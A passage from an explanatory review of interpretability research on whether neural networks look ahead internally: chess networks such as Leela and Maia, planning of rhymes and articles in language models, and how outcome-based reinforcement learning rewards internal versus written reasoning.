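Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on Stockfish's evaluations, which estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network receives a position and one move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. To play, it runs once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. This makes the knight puzzle easier in one respect, because the input already includes the sacrifice, but the network still has to detect the capture and the mate that follow.

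Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss's network resembles their version of Leela in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too, but they did not test this.

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of Ruoss's networks on several kinds of Stockfish label. They also trained their own model, DiffuSearch, which learns to predict future positions as well as moves. All the models used the GPT-2 architecture and had about 7 million parameters.

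| What the model learns to predict | Forward passes per move | Matches Stockfish's move (10,000 games) | Puzzles solved (10,000 games) | Puzzles solved (100,000 games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's move | 1 | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.8% |
| Stockfish's score for a position | one per legal move | 21.5% | 12.2% | 17.4% |
| Stockfish's score for a move | one per legal move | 31.5% | 12.7% | 24.3% |
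| Stockfish's move, then future positions and moves (DiffuSearch) | 20 | 41.3% | 39.5% | 58.5% |

Networks seem to learn more from move scores than from copied moves, but the comparison is uneven. Every legal move in a position yields a score, so the same games gave the score-trained model more than 25 times as many training examples. That model also uses a one-ply search outside the network when it plays. With ten times as many games, a model that copied moves in a single pass overtook the one trained on scores from the smaller set. These results therefore do not show that training on scores rewards lookahead more.

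DiffuSearch's labels include future moves and positions. The model receives the current position and a row of placeholders for the next four moves and the three positions between them. Over 20 passes, it fills in all the placeholders and keeps revising its lowest-confidence predictions. It then plays the first of the four moves.

Ye and colleagues varied what the future part of the label contained. Future moves without positions made the model worse, with 15.1% of its moves matching Stockfish's. Random positions unrelated to the moves barely helped, at 22.7%. Random moves with the positions they led to raised the match rate to 39.5%, nearly as high as the 41.3% with Stockfish's own continuations. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how moves change the board, and little from learning which moves are likely to follow.

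It is less clear that DiffuSearch has learned lookahead, because Ye and colleagues judged the predicted futures as outputs and did not probe or patch the activations. When the model had trained on 10,000 games, its fourth predicted move was legal about half the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The whole procedure also takes 20 forward passes rather than one. A model trained to write out the entire future at once matched Stockfish's next move only 20.6% of the time, slightly less often than the model that predicted the move alone. However, adding attention layers to DiffuSearch helped more than adding passes, so part of the benefit may come from computation within each pass.

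*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Its network, Leela-CF, learned from the search results of an earlier Leela network. Playing its most probable move after one pass, Leela-CF reached an Elo rating of 2,374 and solved 93.5% of the puzzles. Ruoss's largest network, which needs a pass for every legal move, reached 2,299 and 94.2% in the same tests. The two networks differ in design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of search-distilled targets. An older Leela network, built from convolutional layers and about the same size as Leela-CF, solved only 82.1% in a single pass, which suggests that the design of the network may matter as much as the kind of search label.

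### Human moves

The Maia networks predict the move that a human player of a given rating will make. The newest, Maia-3, comes from the same paper as Leela-CF and has the same basic design, with one token for each square. It predicts the player's move correctly in 57.1% of positions from human games.

Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3, which is trained to predict human moves, predicts better if it also receives the previous seven positions, especially for weak players. Leela, by contrast, hardly uses past positions and plays equally well without them, according to Jenner and colleagues. Monroe and colleagues also found that making Maia-3 larger improves its predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Predicting weak players therefore seems to reward using recent positions, while predicting strong players seems to reward more computation. Some of that computation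 could be lookahead, although a larger network can also store more patterns.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied what changes inside Maia-3 when the rating in its input goes up but its weights stay fixed. Litman switched off each of the 128 attention heads in turn, measured how much the score of a particular move changed, and calculated the average layer at which the heads had their effect. As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, this average moved deeper by about half a layer for forks by a pawn, bishop or rook, and by 0.88 layers for knight forks. It also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders.

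Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they improve. The puzzle results give little reason to think that Maia-3 does the same at higher ratings. If a higher rating switched on lookahead, the shift should be larger for a mate in three than for a mate in one, and large for sacrifices. The shifts for mates in one, two and three were similar, and sacrifices shifted no more than the best alternative move in the same position. But Litman's measure shows where the heads act, not what they compute, and it would miss lookahead that operates at every rating. Litman did not test for representations of future moves.

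Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier model, Maia-2, in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for a low-rated player and the best move for a high-rated one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The network apparently encodes as much about the board when it predicts a beginner's move as when it predicts an expert's.

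Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final output layer, separately for each concept, to choose the best move. This raised accuracy in these positions from 14.4% to 82.8% at the lowest ratings. The new layers did much worse on positions involving other concepts, so they had partly learned specialised rules. But a single linear layer can do little calculation, so most of what it used to choose the move must already have been in the activations.

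Maia-2, like Leela on the forgotten puzzles, contains information about a better move than the one it outputs. Leela's label would have been the better move, while Maia-2's label for a beginner is the blunder. A network trained to predict human mistakes may thus still compute the right move, as one would expect if it has to predict players of every strength with the same weights. However, the probed concepts describe the present board, so the probes do not show whether Maia-2 finds the best move by representing what comes after it.

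Jenner's tests would be easy to apply to Maia-3. It has a separate token for h4, and its output stage computes each move's score from the starting and landing squares, as Leela's does. With the rating set high, it should solve enough puzzles to make the tests worthwhile.

### Game transcripts

Chess-GPT, which Karvonen trained in 2024, is closer to a language model than Leela is. According to Litman, it learned only from the moves of games written in order, yet it represents the board and uses that representation. Like OthelloGPT, however, it works out the current board, which Leela receives as input. Jenner and colleagues therefore regard Karvonen's finding as separate from lookahead.

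A transcript model has to reconstruct the board before it can look ahead. According to Monroe and colleagues, emerging evidence suggests that these models repeat the reconstruction at every token instead of dividing the work between tokens. This leaves less computation for following a line of play. If Chess-GPT turned out to look ahead less than Leela, the cause could be the input format rather than the human labels.

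### What else could explain Leela's lookahead

Leela differs from most language models in more than its labels. Its input is the whole board, and because its attention works in both directions, an activation at h4 can influence g6 in one layer and be influenced by g6 in the next. A language model has no token position for a word it has not yet written.

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that attention in both directions could matter a good deal. On the same sequences of positions and moves, an ordinary left-to-right model matched Stockfish's next move 27.4% of the time, compared with 41.3% for DiffuSearch. But DiffuSearch also makes repeated passes, so the gap can't be attributed to attention in both directions alone.

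The one-token-per-square design also makes lookahead easier to find. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store a future move on its landing square, because the output stage reads present moves there. Without such a guess, researchers would have to search many more activations. Some of the apparent difference between chess networks and language models may therefore come from lookahead being easier to detect in chess networks.

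Leela also uses all of its 109 million parameters for chess, whereas a language model has to divide its parameters among many subjects. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that lookahead may be unusually valuable in chess.

The choice of puzzles and altered boards probably exaggerates the contrast further. Filtering them with the tiny network is a reasonable way to test whether lookahead exists, but it does not show how often Leela uses it in an ordinary game. An equivalent test for a language model would keep only passages where a small model fails to anticipate a later word and a large one succeeds. A study that samples ordinary text will find lookahead less often, even if the language model is as capable of it as Leela.

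The labels may still matter despite these differences. Search results may well have made lookahead worth learning, while the visible board and the attention pattern made it easier to discover. But the studies of Leela all examine networks with all these advantages, so they can't show which ones were necessary.

### A comparison that would isolate the labels

Monroe and colleagues have trained two small networks that come close to a controlled comparison. One belongs to the Maia-3 family, and the other, GAB-4M, learned from Leela's searches.

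| | Maia-3-5M | GAB-4M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 8 |
| Activations per square | 256 | 256 |
| Hidden width of per-square sub-networks | 512 | 256 |
| Parameters | 4.9 million | 4.0 million |
| Training positions | human blitz games | Leela's games against itself |
| Move label | the move the person played | the search's shares of trials |
| Player ratings in the input | yes | no |

Running Jenner's tests on this pair would be an easy first step. If GAB-4M represented future moves and the other network did not, the reason might be its training positions rather than its labels. Strong self-play could contain more positions in which a long tactic decides the game. The two networks also trained for different numbers of steps with different settings.

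A cleaner experiment would train the same network design on the same positions and change only the label. For positions from human games, the label could be the move the person played, the move a search tried most often, or the share of trials the search gave each move. If the search's most-tried move led to more lookahead than the human move, the likely reason would be the quality of the move. If the shares led to more lookahead than the most-tried move alone, the extra detail about alternatives would matter too. Repeating the experiment on self-play positions would show how much the result depends on the positions. No person played those games, but Maia-3 could predict the moves of highly rated players.

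The networks would need the same inputs and the same amount of training, with several random starts for each label. Comparing them at equal puzzle strength would also help, because the search-trained network will probably become stronger, and a stronger network might look ahead more regardless of its labels. The test puzzles should be chosen without regard to which ones a particular network solves. Otherwise each network would be tested on puzzles selected to suit it, as Leela was.

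Experimenters who trained the networks from scratch would control the data, so they could also run the test that p.b. first proposed, with a blocking bishop that never appeared in the training data. This test would show how general the lookahead is, which patching cannot show.

Network size may be the main practical difficulty. In the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, the crucial transfer of information happens in layer 12 of 15, and an eight-layer network may be too shallow for an equivalent. GAB-4M solves 64.2% of the puzzles, far fewer than Leela-CF. If neither small network represented future moves, the experiment would provide little evidence about the labels, so it should probably use networks about as deep as Leela. Labelling ten million positions with 600 trials each, as in Leela-CF's training games, would take up to six billion forward passes before the main training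 began.

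## What lookahead has been found in language models?

### Writing towards a rhyme

The best-known evidence that a language model looks ahead comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written this line word by word and found a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the rest of the line to lead up to it.

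To find out which, the researchers trained a transcoder, a substitute for the sub-networks that process each token. It approximates their output with 30 million features. Many of the features stand for a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers then traced "rabbit" back to the features that had made it likely. Several of the most important were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

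When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. They also suppressed both candidates and inserted a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "rabbit" changed the next line to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The words before "rabbit" had changed to suit it, so this example meets the strictest standard of evidence described earlier.

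The 70% figure measures how often Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a plan inserted by researchers, which may differ from how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. The researchers chose to publish cases where their method worked, and they estimate that it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

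### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each of their three main tasks, a small word has to agree with a later word. The model has to choose between "a" and "an" in sentences like the one about the accountant, between "is" and "are", or between the Spanish articles "el" and "la". In the second task, for example, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue "is 1".

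Larger models did better. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Models with at least 8 billion parameters got all the "is" cases right, but smaller ones wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The small models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even after the wrong verb, but they failed to use that number one word earlier to choose the verb. In Spanish, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few features for the coming noun.

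In the "a" or "an" task, the model had features for the planned word, such as "accountant", at the token before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", which seems to be the default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" favours "an" simply because the two words often occur together. They repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that the planned word could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker. Most of the future word's influence on the present one therefore passes through a short chain of other features, including some that represent the choice of article.

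Much smaller models may be able to do this too. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with one to three billion parameters. They found a single direction in the models' token representations that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest, even when the spelling is misleading, as in "hour" and "university". They then invented tokens that differed only along this direction and put them into Chinese sentences for the models to translate. After "I saw", the balance between "a" and "an" shifted with the sound they had given the invented word. No training text contained these words, so the models could not have memorised an article for them.

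Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *What's the Plan?* for 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on questions with different answers, such as "heart" and "eye", and added it at the question mark. This technique, called steering, changed the answer, and in every model it also changed how often "a" or "an" came before the answer. The added vector might encode the article independently of the noun, but Kim and Lee's results with invented words make that explanation less likely in general.

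The tests in these studies were easier than the one the small Qwen-3 models failed, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Kim and Lee put the coming word in the prompt, and Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models could answer. Both measured shifts towards "an", whereas Hanna and Ameisen counted a success only when "an" became the most likely word. In Hanna and Ameisen's 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, far fewer features for the planned word were active when the model wrongly chose "a". The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how reliably they predict the noun before choosing the article and how strongly they prefer "a". Looking one word ahead probably doesn't begin at a sharply defined model size.

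### Why the rhyming experiments disagree

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 rhymes couplets with hardly any planning. The model writes most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end, features that mark the approaching line end become active, and attention heads attend to the end of the first line and copy its sound. This is a good but imperfect substitute for planning. The word to rhyme with stays available throughout, but even the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time.

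In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word was active slightly before the word appeared. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". The researchers strengthened such features while the models continued children's stories. Larger models more often wrote phrases that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the largest, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

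Ma and Rui compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the larger models, a probe at the line break in a rhyming couplet could predict the coming rhyme word, about eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The couplet result need not mean planning, since the information at the line break may just be copied from the word before it.

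Ma and Rui therefore also replaced the activations at the line break with those from a line ending in a different sound, such as "fear" in place of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations in a single layer changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions, and replacing them in all layers changed it in 67%. In the other 13 models, replacing them in all layers changed it in at most 7%. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because one of the 13, Llama-3.1-70B, is larger than Gemma-3-27B. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain (the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%), but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be due to chance.

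They traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word of a line to the line break after it. Around layer 30, replacing the activations at that word stops changing the rhyme, and replacing those at the line break starts to change it. But the test measured only whether the new line rhymed with the substituted sound. A stored sound limits which word can end the new line but doesn't determine it, so this is weaker evidence of lookahead than the features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

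Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is universal among their models, while Ma and Rui found an active planning site in only one of theirs. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as planning. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models, which they treat as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui got similar results at that position in most of their models, but they interpret them as the model looking back at the word it has to rhyme with. Ma and Rui's interpretation seems right, because changing the activations of "fright" to those of "fear" is much like changing the first line, and any model that can rhyme should respond to that, even if it doesn't plan ahead.

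Maar and colleagues have better evidence from a second test, of whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines, shortened the same way, led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the old one. Steering had therefore changed the earlier words to suit the new rhyme.

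Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in a related test. They took a line written under steering and the original line, removed the last word from each, and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, but the continued steering may have been strong enough to hide a modest difference between them. Maar and colleagues' test may instead overstate the preparation. A steering vector averaged over lines that end in "night" or "light" may also carry the meanings of those words, and a line about lamps and darkness will tend to end in one of them without any plan. The true amount of preparation probably lies between the two tests' results.

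Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Inserting a word's feature at the line break strongly affected the next token but not the rhyme. In one setup, the inserted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the inserted word and keeps the poem's own rhyme. In one of the models, Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in the word to rhyme with. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

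The table shows what happened in each study when researchers changed activations at the two positions. A dash means the study did not run that test.

| Study | Models | Rhyme changes from the last word of the previous line | Rhyme changes from the line break | Words before the rhyme prepare for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No (one poem) | Yes | Yes |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Yes | Clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes |
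| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Yes, in most | Only in Gemma-3-27B | – |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Yes, in the larger models | – | Little sign |
| Jacopin | 4 open models, 0.6B–2.6B | No | No | – |

Finding no effect at one position is weak evidence that the rhyme has no influence until the end. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the line break or to both in Gemma 3 27B. The model still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes fairly well when only one was blocked, but not when both were. A model can therefore lose the information at the line break and recover it from the last word.

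The measured effect also depends on which feature is chosen. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin had no tool for doing this and picked features by the words they make more likely, which favours features that act on the next token. In one of Jacopin's models, swapping one inserted feature for another changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, though even the higher probability was under 1%.

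Comparing models by steering has a similar problem. Jacopin found that the steering vectors from Maar and colleagues' method had a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier can therefore disturb one model much more than another.

### Paths with more than one right answer

Rhymes are a convenient test of lookahead because researchers know roughly what the plan should contain and where the line will end. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) specifies both the final word and the length in the prompt, for example by requesting a 10-word sentence that ends in "telescope". The model almost always produced exactly the requested length for lengths of up to 10 words. The researchers used the task to identify "countdown" attention heads. Tracking how much of the sentence is left helps a model reach the final word at the right point, but the model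 did not have to choose that word.

Path-finding requires more, since the model has to work out which way to go. To measure how far ahead the small grammar and path-finding models in *Internal Planning in Language Models* computed, the researchers compressed all the activations from the prompt into a single code, A, and those behind each later token into another, B. They then measured the mutual information between the two,

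I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

which is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other and grows as the codes become more closely related.

In the grammar task, this information had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. On paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than about the first. This would make sense if the model works backwards from the goal, although the second node may just be easier to predict.

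Each graph had two correct paths to the goal and one decoy that did not reach it, so the researchers could also measure what the model represents about the correct path it does not take. In models trained on next-token prediction, the model's encoding of the prompt had 7.6 times as much information about this path as about the decoy on short graphs, and 1.45 times as much on longer ones. The activations therefore distinguish correct paths from the decoy.

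This does not show that the model compares the two correct paths. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three reasons why researchers might be able to read an unused alternative from a model's activations. The model may have worked out where the alternative leads, the activations may only encode relations in the environment, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer. A simple procedure would also produce the result in these graphs. A model that traces back from the goal finds both correct paths and never reaches the decoy, so it can take either path.

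The results on short graphs are much better evidence of lookahead than those on longer ones. The models solved 92% of the short graphs but only 60% of the long. If the decoy leaves the start node, as it seems to in the paper's example, a model could be right about two-thirds of the time by choosing one of three directions at random. The short paths have three steps, which is also as far as the small transformer of Xu and colleagues got on star graphs.

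### Tokens are not plies

Leela's lookahead seems to reach about seven plies, and the rhyme in a couplet is about eight tokens away, but these distances are not comparable. Each ply changes the position, and every second one belongs to an opponent trying to make the plan fail. Many tokens involve hardly any choice. In "in the night", for example, a model that has settled on "night" has almost nothing left to decide about the two words before it.

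A planned rhyme also differs from a line of play. In the knight sacrifice, the rook's mate is possible only because of the two moves before it, so the network has to represent a move that depends on others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break, it represents a goal that many different lines of verse could reach. It still has to do nearly all the work of writing a line that ends with that word, and it can spread that work over later forward passes.

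Writing "an" before "accountant" is probably the closest match to the chess sacrifice, since both choices are right only because of what follows. But the noun comes immediately after the article, and a mistake does little harm. A model that has written "a" can still finish the sentence with "bookkeeper", whereas a player can't take back a knight sacrificed for nothing.

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" show that a language model can represent two candidates at once, as Leela apparently does with two good first moves. There is no good evidence that either network computes where each option leads and picks the better one. Writing a couplet may not require that comparison, because any rhyme that makes sense is good enough.

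The test cases do not allow a comparison of how often or how strongly chess networks and language models look ahead. Jenner and colleagues filtered out the easy chess puzzles, but the researchers who studied couplets did not exclude lines that a model could easily finish without planning. The interventions also differed, since the chess experiments mostly replaced an activation with one from a similar position, while Lindsey and colleagues inserted a word unrelated to the poem. Inserting an unrelated word shows what a model can do with a plan, but it shows less about how much the model depends on its own plans.

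### What models learn from prediction alone

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model that was trained further after learning to predict text. Lindsey and colleagues did not examine an earlier version, so their result can't show which stage of training produced the planning. Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments and Kim and Lee's have the same limitation, because they used models trained further to follow instructions. For many open models, however, researchers can also test the base model, which has only learned to predict the next token.

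Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen-3. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models chose "an" correctly more often, so looking one word ahead does not require any training after pretraining. But when the choice was between "is" and "are", only the instruction-trained models learned to use "is" reliably. The base models could do the arithmetic but did not use it in time to choose the verb. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that each version does better on the task that resembles its training data, since sentences about professions are common in ordinary text and instruction training includes a lot of mathematics.

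Steering also changed the articles and rhymes of the base models in Maar and colleagues' study. Steering at the line break worked in both the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Whatever mechanism moves the rhyme to the line break in these models therefore develops during next-token prediction.

Instruction-trained models generally scored higher than base models on Maar and colleagues' measures of planning. But they also rhymed more consistently, and scores on these measures rise with rhyming ability, so part of the difference may come from how often a model tries to rhyme. Jacopin's base models never rhymed from a bare prompt, but rhymed 78% of the time after an opening that established the pattern, so a base model that shows no planning may not have recognised the text as a poem.

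These controls separate next-token prediction from later training, but they do not isolate the effect of human text, because recent models' pretraining data can include text written by other models. Some of that text may spell out reasoning that people usually leave out. The small models trained from scratch on graphs avoid this problem, but they learned from computer-generated paths, which reward lookahead far more consistently than ordinary prose does.

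## Does rewarding outcomes favour lookahead inside the network or reasoning in writing?

After pretraining, developers train many language models further with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer. This credits early words for what they lead to, so it seems to reward looking ahead inside the network directly. Reasoning in writing can earn the same reward, and these models can usually write out their reasoning before they answer.

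### How a final result trains an early token

Most of these methods build on the policy gradient. For an attempt with tokens x₁ to xₙ and reward R, the basic loss is

−R Σ log q(xₘ | question, x₁ … xₘ₋₁),

where q is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Without the factor R, this is the loss for next-token prediction. Here, however, the final result multiplies the term for every token, and the text comes from the model itself. Averaged over many attempts, gradient descent on this loss raises the expected reward.

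A model could play out the knight puzzle against an opponent, with a reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 for anything else. Training on an attempt that begins with the knight sacrifice on g6 and ends in mate would make the model more likely to play that sacrifice, although the mate comes two plies later.

The strength of this effect depends on how often the model tries the move. If the model chooses move a with probability q(a), the slope of the expected reward with respect to that move's score is

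q(a) · (r(a) − r̄),

where r(a) is the average reward of attempts that begin with a, and r̄ is the average over all attempts. In the earlier invented position, the model gives the sacrifice a probability of 5%. If the sacrifice always leads to mate and no other move does, the slope is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The search label produced a slope of 0.88. The two are in different units, but they change in opposite directions as the move gets rarer. At a probability of 0.1%, the reward's slope falls to 0.001, while the search label's rises to 0.93. A search label can teach a move the network almost never plays, whereas a reward can only reinforce moves the model tries.

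The credit for the sacrifice also depends on how well the model plays afterwards. If it finds the rook's mate only one time in five, r(a) is 0.2 and the slope drops to about 0.01. The model therefore has to learn to finish the line before the reward can train it to play the sacrifice. A tree search depends less on the network's later play because it concentrates its trials on the best continuations it finds.

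### Training on the model's own successes

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that this kind of training can be equivalent to imitation. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty (a term that keeps the model close to its original probabilities), the policy-gradient loss is the same as the loss for supervised training on the model's own correct attempts. This is because the reward multiplies all of an attempt's terms by zero if it fails and by one if it succeeds.

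Any advantage over ordinary supervised training must therefore come from the data. As the model explores, it finds correct answers that were not in the original training set, and these become new training examples. Wang and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a fixed graph of 100 nodes. The model had to write a path from a start node to a target without seeing the graph in its prompt. They first gave it supervised training on random paths, then continued that training on the same paths for one copy and used policy gradient for others. On new pairs of nodes, accuracy kept falling for the first copy but improved for those trained by policy gradient.

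They also prove that the best solution for supervised training reproduces how often each next node followed a given current node and target in the data. Supervised training therefore doesn't reward combining links from different paths. Exploration helps because the model sometimes produces such combinations by chance, and the reward reinforces them.

But the reward does nothing to preserve variety. Without a KL penalty, the model kept narrowing its choices after reaching 100% accuracy on its training pairs, until it wrote only one path for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall. A KL penalty kept more variety but limited how much the model could improve.

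The model here had a single layer, and its choice depended almost entirely on the current node and the target. It could choose well by storing a table of which neighbours lead towards which targets, without working out a route, so it probably did not learn lookahead.

The theorem also suggests that outcome rewards alone would not solve the star-graph problem described earlier. Each star graph has exactly one correct path, so the model's successful outputs are the same sequences that supervised training would supply. Like the label, the reward shows which first node was right but not how to find it.

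Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which developers rarely use for language models. It trains the score of each token to match the immediate reward plus the best score available at the next step, so an early choice gets credit for its best continuation instead of the one the model wrote. When they rewarded only a complete correct path, accuracy fell to nearly zero. When they rewarded reaching the target and penalised links that did not exist, Q-learning did better on new pairs than the policy gradient, and its outputs stayed varied.

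### Sparse and dense rewards in chess

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, compared a sparse and a dense reward for training language models on chess. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on about 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each model received the position and a list of legal moves, wrote some reasoning and then chose a move. The sparse reward was 1 for the solution and 0 for any other move. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' networks, which was trained on Stockfish's evaluations.

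The dense reward generally worked better, and the sparse reward failed completely for two of the three models. Limited exploration is a likely reason. Hwang and colleagues used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at each question. If a model plays a sacrifice 5% of the time, all of its attempts in a group of eight will miss it about two-thirds of the time. Every attempt then gets a sparse reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. The dense reward still ranks the moves the model tried, but it may reinforce the quiet move.

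Models trained with the dense reward also did better than models trained to give the solution without reasoning. But all of them levelled off at 25–30% of the puzzles, whereas a chess model rated 1,800 solves 66.5%. First training the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 made their written reasoning more thorough but did not raise this limit.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models lacked chess knowledge. When asked for the position after one to five given moves, no model gave a correct answer. The test presumably counted an answer with one misplaced piece as wrong, so it may understate what the models had learned. But the instruction-trained versions also chose the better of two moves only 52% to 54% of the time, barely above chance. A model that can't keep track of the board can't reliably follow a line of play in writing either.

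The study does not show whether either reward changed lookahead inside the network, because the models always wrote before they moved. The dense reward also carries less information than AlphaZero's target, because it scores only the move the model chose, while AlphaZero's target compares all the legal moves by the share of search trials each received.

### Outcome rewards need easy questions

The difficulty of the training questions matters for exploration too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with two separate chains of nodes. The model sees a starting node and all the links in arbitrary order, and has to name the last node in the starting node's chain. It can write other nodes first, but it earns the reward only if it reaches the right last node.

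If a simplified one-layer transformer starts with a slight tendency to move forward, the policy gradient can provably teach it to follow the links one by one, provided enough questions start near the end of a chain. The training time then grows at most with the square of the chain's length, and the trained model can follow a chain from any starting point. If all the questions start far from the end, the model hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length. This is because early in training it sometimes jumps from one chain to the other, and on a long route it almost certainly does so. Its final answer is then as likely to be wrong as right, so slightly better steps barely affect the reward.

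Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations. When trained only on problems of the highest complexity, 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%. Easier cases similarly helped models learn to trace star graphs internally.

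The model learned a direct method, even though the reward did not penalise long answers that went back and forth before reaching the solution. In 98 of 100 correct solutions to problems where the relevant equations formed a single chain, the model first traced the chain back from the variable it had to solve for and then calculated the values in order. Outcome rewards had taught the model to plan in writing, so each forward pass had only a small step to work out.

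### Why writing is usually the easier way

Written reasoning can greatly reduce how much a model stands to gain from internal lookahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 30% of chess puzzles from patterns alone, 60% if it also looks ahead internally, 90% if it writes out lines of play, and 92% if it does both. Internal lookahead adds 30 percentage points if the model has to answer at once, but only 2 once it has learned to write out the lines.

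Reasoning in writing is probably easier for a model to discover than internal lookahead, though it could learn internal lookahead first. When a model makes several attempts at a question, the attempts differ in their words but use the same weights. One attempt may include a useful written step by chance, which the reward can then reinforce. If the network has no mechanism for looking ahead internally, none of the attempts will use one, so gradient descent has to build it through small changes to the weights. Pretraining also makes written reasoning more likely from the start, since people often write down their steps.

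AlphaZero's policy network cannot write out intermediate steps, and its training penalises any difference between its first guess and the search's result. A reasoning model, by contrast, can correct its first guess by writing, and its reward depends only on the final answer, so the basic method does not train it to reach that answer before writing the reasoning.

Rewarding outcomes still gives the model some incentive to look ahead internally, because it has to choose which line to write out first. A forward pass that anticipates which line will work can save a lot of text. If length is limited, a poor first choice may leave too little room to reach the answer. AlphaZero's policy network directs its search in a similar way, but here the reward for a good choice is much less direct than a label from the search itself.

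### The limits of one forward pass

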